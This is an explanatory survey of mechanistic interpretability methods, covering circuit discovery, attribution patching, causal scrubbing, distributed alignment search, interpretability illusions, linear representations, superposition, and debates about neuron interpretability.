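Removing random sets of heads or entire classes left only a small gap, and on these tests the full circuit did better than the simpler one. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody knew how to interpret them.

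*Minimality* requires each head to affect the result once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit suggested a way to fool the model. If the model depends on noticing repeated names, repeating the wrong one should confuse it. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the final sentence, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

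The account of the name movers and S-inhibition heads is worth following step by step, and so is the completeness test.

### When the model repairs itself

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

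*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token is ranked highest. If an ablation weakens that token, those layers suppress it less, so part of the drop may be reversed without any backup head. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing a large vector from the residual stream makes everything else larger after rescaling.

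An ablation may therefore greatly understate what a component normally contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, so a head that adds 2 points to a logit might appear to add only 0.6. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect is a warning sign of this compensation. Denoising can help because it tests whether one component is enough, without requiring its backups to fail. Research continues, with papers from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

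### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the patching part with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which heads and MLP layers are nodes, and an edge connects any component to a later one that reads its output. Sawant and Krejčí describe how it works backwards from the output:

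1. Take an edge leading into the current node and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much the model's predictions change, usually with KL divergence.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. When all the edges into a node are done, move to the next node back.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits that people had found by hand, including much of the one for IOI. It automates only the search, so someone still has to choose the task, the prompts and the metric, and then work out what the remaining parts do. Redundancy is also a problem, because if either of two heads is enough for the task, the algorithm can delete the first one it tests and keep the second, which makes the second look essential.

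It is also slow, because each edge needs its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. The estimate is the change in an activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric changes as the activation does:

estimated effect = (*a*(new) − *a*(old)) · gradient of the metric at *a*(old)

Suppose an activation is (2, 1) in the original run and (0, 3) in the other. If the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated change in the logit difference is (−2)(0.5) + (2)(−0.2) = −1.4. Computing this estimate for every activation in the model takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients.

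The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate, which is often wrong. For example, if a metric equals twice a neuron's value when that value is positive and zero otherwise, moving the value from −1 to 3 raises the metric from 0 to 6. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Similarly, when an attention head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in the scores barely changes where it attends, but a large one could redirect it completely. The estimate can also be wrong when a component helps through one path and hurts through another, because a small error in either path can hide the real effect.

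Variants with *integrated gradients* take the gradient at several points along the way and average them. In the neuron example, the gradients at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 2, 2 and 2. Their average, 1.5, times the change of 4 gives the correct answer, 6. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, corrected for both, and bounded the chance that important components were still being missed. They recommend the method as a filter before exact patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction and describes another recent method that learns the typical errors from a few exact measurements.

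*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges and recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. But resemblance to a known circuit is a poor test of whether a circuit is faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual one but had a faithfulness of 0%, because it lacked connections it needed.

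### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. The circuit part uses IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. Its four main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. (Another part tests methods for finding a particular variable inside an activation.)

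The benchmark defines faithfulness as a share of the full model's logit difference:

*f* = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The CMD score is the average distance between *f* and 1, so lower is better and zero means the circuits behave just like the model. The CPR score is the average of *f*. It is higher for circuits that do well on the task, and it can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. Earlier papers had often confused matching the model's behaviour with doing well on the task.

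These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
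| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Averaging gradients between the two inputs was the best method overall, though not on every task. Choosing whole components did badly because choosing a component also includes all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact patching sometimes did worse than an approximation. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing one edge doesn't always predict the effect of removing many.

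The type of ablation also made a large difference. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when activations were replaced with values from another prompt and 0.29 when they were replaced with averages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the benchmark also uses values from another prompt to evaluate the circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from a competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, which lowered CMD on the Qwen colour task to 0.04. Another repeatedly resampled the training examples and discarded edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This matched or beat the earlier methods on most IOI tests but did worse on the colour task in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for simple attribution patching. No method is reliably the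 best yet. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results in Llama for RelP, which replaces the usual gradients with a different rule for assigning credit.

Zhang and colleagues describe combining methods by ranking edges with a fast estimate and then confirming the important ones by patching or ablation. The contrast pairs can come from existing data. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot answers, uses the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. Other behaviours have no obvious pair of answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt can pull a model's estimate towards it. The researchers checked that their metric tracked this behaviour before searching for a circuit.

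## Testing whether an explanation is right

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour even if researchers are wrong about what its parts do. When Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their indirect-object circuit, they left its 26 heads running normally, so the test couldn't show whether an S-inhibition head passes on a name's position. Testing what each part does, and not just which parts belong in the circuit, takes a different kind of experiment.

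### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by swapping outputs inside the model in ways that shouldn't hurt performance if the explanation is right. If a head only registers whether the previous word was "cat", its output on one text where that is true should be interchangeable with its output on any other such text. If a head is irrelevant, its output on any text should work as a replacement. The method makes all the permitted swaps at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

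Suppose a model reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number play no part. One test, on the input (5, 6, 7), might go like this:

1. Choose another input for which D should also answer "yes", say (1, 9, 2). Here the first number fails its check and the second passes.
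2. Run A on a first number that also fails, with the other two numbers taken from an unrelated input. It might receive (2, 0, 5).
3. Run B on a second number that also passes, again with unrelated numbers around it, such as (0, 6, 8).
4. Run C on any input, such as (4, 1, 1).
5. Give D all three results and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, A returns "no", B returns "yes" and D still returns "yes". Suppose instead that A checks both numbers and B always returns "no". The unaltered model still gets every input right, but in the scrubbed run A receives 2 and 0 and returns "no", so D gives the wrong answer.

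The researchers tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored their explanation on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with randomly shuffled labels. The explanation scored 84% or 88% when they specified the inputs to only some of the important heads, and 72% when they specified the inputs to all of them. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

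The result was worse for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, where the simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens and added several other paths. The simple account is still a good introduction, but it leaves out most of what makes these heads useful on real text.

It's hard to know what a score like 86% means. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. A high score can also be misleading, since the method can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that omits parts holding a mechanism back, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, because scrambling those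 parts may improve performance.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later said that these negative results led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He thought few people had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. It has had some use on toy models, and another researcher reported that the account of modular addition held up quite well. In his 2024 reading list, Nanda calls causal scrubbing his favourite attempt at measuring how good an explanation is, but suggests that researchers can usually skip the nested swaps. The informal description and the limitations are the parts to read, since the pseudocode mostly repeats the description.

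*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each one preserves the behaviour, confines it to a small part of the model and contains nothing unnecessary. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Someone might have a good idea of the algorithm a network uses but not know where the network keeps the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to search for them. Its standard is *causal abstraction*, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same answer as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025)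 develops this into a general theory for the field.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers take a variable's value from a second input, insert it into both the algorithm and the network, and compare the answers. The share of swaps on which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The paper's simplest example is a network that computes "and". It reads two values (1 for true, 0 for false), rotates them by 20° to get two hidden numbers, adds those numbers, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. Suppose the original input is (false, true) and the second input is (true, true). If the algorithm takes its first variable from the second input, both variables are true, so the answer should change from "false" to "true".

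| Run | Hidden numbers | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Second input | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Original, with the first hidden number swapped | 0.60, 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Original, with a rotated direction swapped | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network is always right on ordinary inputs, but swapping the first neuron's value gives the wrong answer because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° separates the inputs, and swapping the value along one of the new directions gives the right answer.

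In a real network nobody knows the right rotation. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, freezes the network and uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the number of dimensions.

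Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that reads two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. They found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" that gave 100% interchange accuracy, whereas a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, with chance at about 50%. They measured these scores on the same data they used to learn the rotations, so the results are less impressive than they look.

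Their second test shows why rival explanations matter. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm that records whether one word implies the other and whether the sentence contains a negation. But a rival algorithm that stored only the identity of the first word scored up to 96% in the same layer. The researchers could then split the supposed "implies" representation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, which showed that the network was storing the pair of words rather than the relation between them. A similar split failed on the network that compares pairs, which is better evidence that this network represents sameness.

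The researchers also ran DAS on networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took this as reassurance that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing. The result with large hidden layers is also a warning, because a search over enough random structure will eventually find something that works.

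The "and" example and the two results tables are enough for a first reading. In his list, Nanda treats the search for a subspace by gradient descent as the paper's only essential idea.

### One neuron, several stories

A simpler way to explain a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's last layer. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On novels, its top sentences described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags.

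To see how common this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real, but the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Randomly chosen directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

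Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that what a direction's top examples have in common varies by dataset because BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction would then tend to come from one cluster and share some trait, but the cluster would differ between datasets. The paper's introduction and annotation results explain the problem, which applies to any paper that explains a feature by listing its top examples.

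### A patch that opens a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Patching can therefore mislead, even though it seems safer than reading examples because it changes the model's output.

Their toy network copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

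output = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃

The third value alone determines the output. The first is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Patching along the direction of either the first or the second value alone doesn't change the output.

Now patch along the two together, in the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. If the original input is 1 and the second input is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch measures how far apart they are along *v* and adds that much of *v* to the original:

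(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) *v* = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5

The network behaves as if its input were 5, yet *h*₃ is still 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and used it to activate the dormant value.

This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of an MLP layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. In the indirect-object task, the name movers use information about which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that carries this information, both in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and in the residual stream just after it.

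| What they patched | Drop in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The entire MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

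Most suspiciously, patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while patching the entire layer had none. The researchers tested on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting doesn't explain this. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. By contrast, a direction found in the residual stream still worked after removing the part the model ignores, and it closely matched the direction the name mover heads read.

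The same mechanism could explain Hase and colleagues' puzzle about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing one direction of activity can closely approximate a ROME edit, and that the effect almost disappears without the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that the test would reject even the good direction in the toy network, *h*₃. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a patch along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the shortened vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the patch moves the output to 5. What remains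 of the illusory direction points the same way and so also moves the output to 5, which means the toy network is too small for this test to tell good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They read the 4% of changed answers in the MLP layer as a failure to find anything, especially since DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream. They also noted that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with this much effect would together change the answer. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues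 replied that such a direction shows only that the model can return the second prompt's answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the name's position, so their dispute is largely about what to call the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues' toy example and their comparison of the MLP layer with the residual stream are worth reading closely, while the algebra linking patches to edits can be left for later.

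### More than one explanation can pass

Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the place of the faithful one, so the distinction here depends partly on how we describe the network.

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), tested whether the field's usual criteria identify a single explanation, using simple logical functions and networks small enough to check every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could match the same network with perfect interchange accuracy. This matters more to someone who wants to know the actual reason for an answer than to someone who wants to predict or control the model, because two explanations that make the same predictions are equally useful for those purposes.

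The problem gets worse when researchers allow more complicated matches. DAS originally used rotations, but its definitions also work for other invertible functions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in that broader form. If every input produces slightly different activations, a flexible enough function can assign each activation the values the algorithm requires, then translate every swapped combination back into an activation that produces the right answer. The function itself then solves the task, so the match would succeed with almost any network.

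In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this argument and obtained perfect interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task from language models with random weights. Causal abstraction therefore reveals little about a network unless researchers limit the allowed functions. They can allow only rotations, but that assumes networks store variables along directions.

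### Four questions for a new paper

1. What is the baseline? Redwood Research's percentages mean something only because 0% and 100% have definitions. For a patched direction, the comparison should include patching the whole component, which is how Makelov and colleagues caught the problem in the MLP layer.
2. Does the method also succeed where there is nothing to find? Bolukbasi and colleagues tried random directions, and Sutter and colleagues tried models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders later faced the same test.
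3. Does the explanation work on inputs that played no part in finding it? Wu and colleagues ask for separate test examples, and the BERT paper shows why some of them should come from a different dataset.
4. How well does the best rival explanation score? Geiger and colleagues' perfect match for "implies" looked much less convincing once an algorithm that stored one word had scored 96%.

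## How concepts are stored: directions, superposition and neurons

Researchers call the idea that networks store information along directions the linear representation hypothesis, and most of the field relies on it. In its usual form, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the network combines concepts by adding their vectors:

activation ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, and *a*ᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. On any one input, *a*ᵢ is zero for most concepts.

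The idea that concepts are stored as directions is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that in a set of learned word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". The transformer architecture also makes the idea plausible. Every attention head and MLP layer starts by taking dot products with the residual stream, so the next component can most easily use information stored along a direction. Experiments were still needed to show how far the idea holds.

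### Black and white, or mine and yours

One of the best-known tests used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about one in 10,000. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the transformer's activations. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong.

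The researchers also adjusted the activations until the probe's output for a square changed to a different piece, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the model represented the board and used it to predict moves, but apparently didn't store it as directions.

When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the error of linear probes fell below 1%. A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for my piece and −1 for yours, and let *p* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece is then *m* × *p*, where 1 is black and −1 is white:

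| | Black to move (*p* = 1) | White to move (*p* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (*m* = 1) | Black | White |
| Yours (*m* = −1) | White | Black |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of *m* and *p*, and no choice of weights separates the black cells from the white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The model plays both sides under the same rule for legal moves, so it has no particular need to represent a cell as black.

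The 2023 paper also reports flipping pieces by adding a vector to the activations, which changed the model's moves about as well as the earlier, more complicated intervention had. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a linear code, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable. But results from one small model of one board game can't establish the hypothesis for language. The 2023 paper is short, and its sections on probing and intervention are worth reading in full. The 2022 paper is worth reading for its interventions.

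### Adding a concept

Steering vectors test the hypothesis in language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, used a very simple recipe:

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and save the residual stream at one layer.
2. Do the same for "Hate", and subtract.
3. Multiply the difference by a chosen number and add it to the stream at that layer while the model processes a new prompt.

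With this vector added, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" affectionately. The method required no training, and the same vector also worked on prompts unrelated to the two words. Later methods average the difference over many pairs of texts, which removes the quirks of any single pair. Researchers have since found that refusal in many chatbots depends largely on one direction.

Steering gives causal evidence that a direction affects the output, but as with Makelov and colleagues' illusory directions, this doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. A vector that is only partly aligned with the right direction can also change the output as intended. Adding too large a multiple of the vector tends to produce nonsense.

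### Circles and curves

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They called a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle qualifies, because a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving an activation around the circle changed the answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which require addition modulo 7.

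The circle is evidence against the strict claim that every concept is a single direction. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that concepts are stored linearly, because a circle lies in a plane and a later layer can compute a position on it with two dot products.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model writes fixed-width lines, it must track how many characters the current line contains. It stores this count along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would put 50 and 51 so close together that a later layer could hardly separate them, and a separate direction for every count, which would take far too much room. To decide whether the next word fits, attention heads rotate this curve against a similar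 one for the line width, so that the two match up when the line is nearly full. The sections on the counting curve and on the heads that compare it with the line width are the ones to read first.

Steering is also harder when a concept is stored along a curve. *The world inside neural networks*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model of Mountain Car, a simple simulated driving task. Moving the model's activation in a straight line between two car positions took it through regions where the output became garbled. Some lines crossed another part of the curve, which made the car jump to the position represented there. A direction seems a good first guess for something that is either present or absent, such as French text, but for a quantity or a cycle it's better to plot the activations before steering along a line.

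### Five features in two dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a network small enough to show when packing in extra features pays off. It compresses a list of feature values *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover the list:

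*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Each entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the dot product of two of these directions. If the directions for features *i* and *j* are not at right angles, the presence of one feature adds something to the output for the other. This is called interference.

Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by how important each feature is:

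loss = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The other setting is sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the network found three different solutions:

| Sparsity | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
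| 90% | All five, as a pentagon |

An opposite pair works because a feature with value 1 adds −1 to its partner's output, and ReLU turns that into zero. Errors occur only when both features are present. Without ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error, and the network would do best by keeping two features and dropping the others.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. The dot products are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Label the features A to E in order around the pentagon, and set *b* to zero. The outputs are then:

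| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

A feature on its own comes through well, with faint traces of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove those traces but also weaken A, which slightly longer vectors could offset. In the last row, A and C nearly cancel each other, and the strongest output is B, which wasn't in the input. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explanation for general readers, gives the example of a network that receives "dog" and "heart" and mistakes them for "apple".

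The pentagon is worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, all five matter equally, and each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the rest. The average squared error of the pentagon in the table is about 0.06. A network that gives two features a dimension each and outputs the average for the other three has an error of about 0.14. If each feature is present on half of inputs, the pentagon's error rises to 1.18 and the other network's only to 0.75.

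Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 XL's residual stream, typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.025, so thousands of features can overlap with little interference as long as few are present together. Recovering these features requires learning their directions from data, which is the purpose of dictionary learning.

Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features in advance and made them sparse. Their experiment shows that superposition is a good solution under those conditions, but it can't establish whether language models meet them.

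### Looking for it in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons and compared how well the probes worked as that number changed. The model may have a neuron for a property if one neuron is enough to detect it, but if the probe needs many, the information is spread across them.

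"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports that some neurons responded specifically to French text, while compound words such as "social security" seemed to depend on many neurons, each of which also responded to other things. For example, one neuron might fire for "social security" and "blood pressure", and another for "social security" and "ice cream". Neither neuron alone identifies "social security", but it is the only one of the three phrases that makes both fire. By combining neurons this way, a layer could detect far more phrases than it has neurons.

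In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda, one of the researchers, recommends skimming the probing method and concentrating on the case studies and the explanation of superposition in the first appendix. The same list includes *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts in which he, Rajamanoharan and others tried to work out how MLP layers store facts. They failed, but they ruled out some simple accounts and found further signs of superposition, since the model stored many more facts than it had neurons. The first post most deserves a careful read.

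### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

If neurons are hard for people to interpret, a language model might at least get through more of them. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then read new passages and used only the explanation to predict the activation on each token.
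3. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The last two steps tested each explanation, because a vague one gives poor predictions. Only about 1.7% of neurons had an explanation that scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49), so even these explanations were incomplete.

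A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 missed the meaning, or that GPT-4 understood it but simulated the neuron badly. Most readers took the result as more evidence that neurons were the wrong unit to study, and the method later became a standard way to label learned features. The description of the three steps is still useful because newer work keeps the same structure.

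### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He was disputing his own work, since he had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that *Zoom In* described as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter most because detecting cats and cars would not explain why the neuron fires for a pool table. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings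 Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata also revisits the car circuit, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store the concept of a car in neurons that mostly detect dogs. Under the earlier interpretation, later neurons would recover the car from the combined activity of those neurons. Cammarata found nothing in the network that does this, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

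He proposes *recursive generalization* instead of superposition: a neuron learns one pattern early in training and later comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call these patterns unrelated. Under superposition, a neuron can combine almost any two features that rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization requires a chain of similarity between them.

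His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas the toy model would suggest that less room leads to more packing. This seriously challenges the old reading of InceptionV1, but it rests on one researcher's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

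He gives examples from language models of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things until better tools showed the connection. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also to text where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed the second pattern because it looked only at earlier text. thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another case, in which a neuron fired on "pr" and on strings of encoded web addresses. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

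This style of explanation is risky because a determined person can find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and explains it by noting that Italy makes all of them. Checking whether the neuron also fired for other Italian products would show whether this explanation was a discovery or a just-so story.

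### Why 1.7% and 90% don't compare

People have repeated Cammarata's percentages much more widely than his argument. He and his tools now find one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 2023 figure for the same model was 1.7%. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

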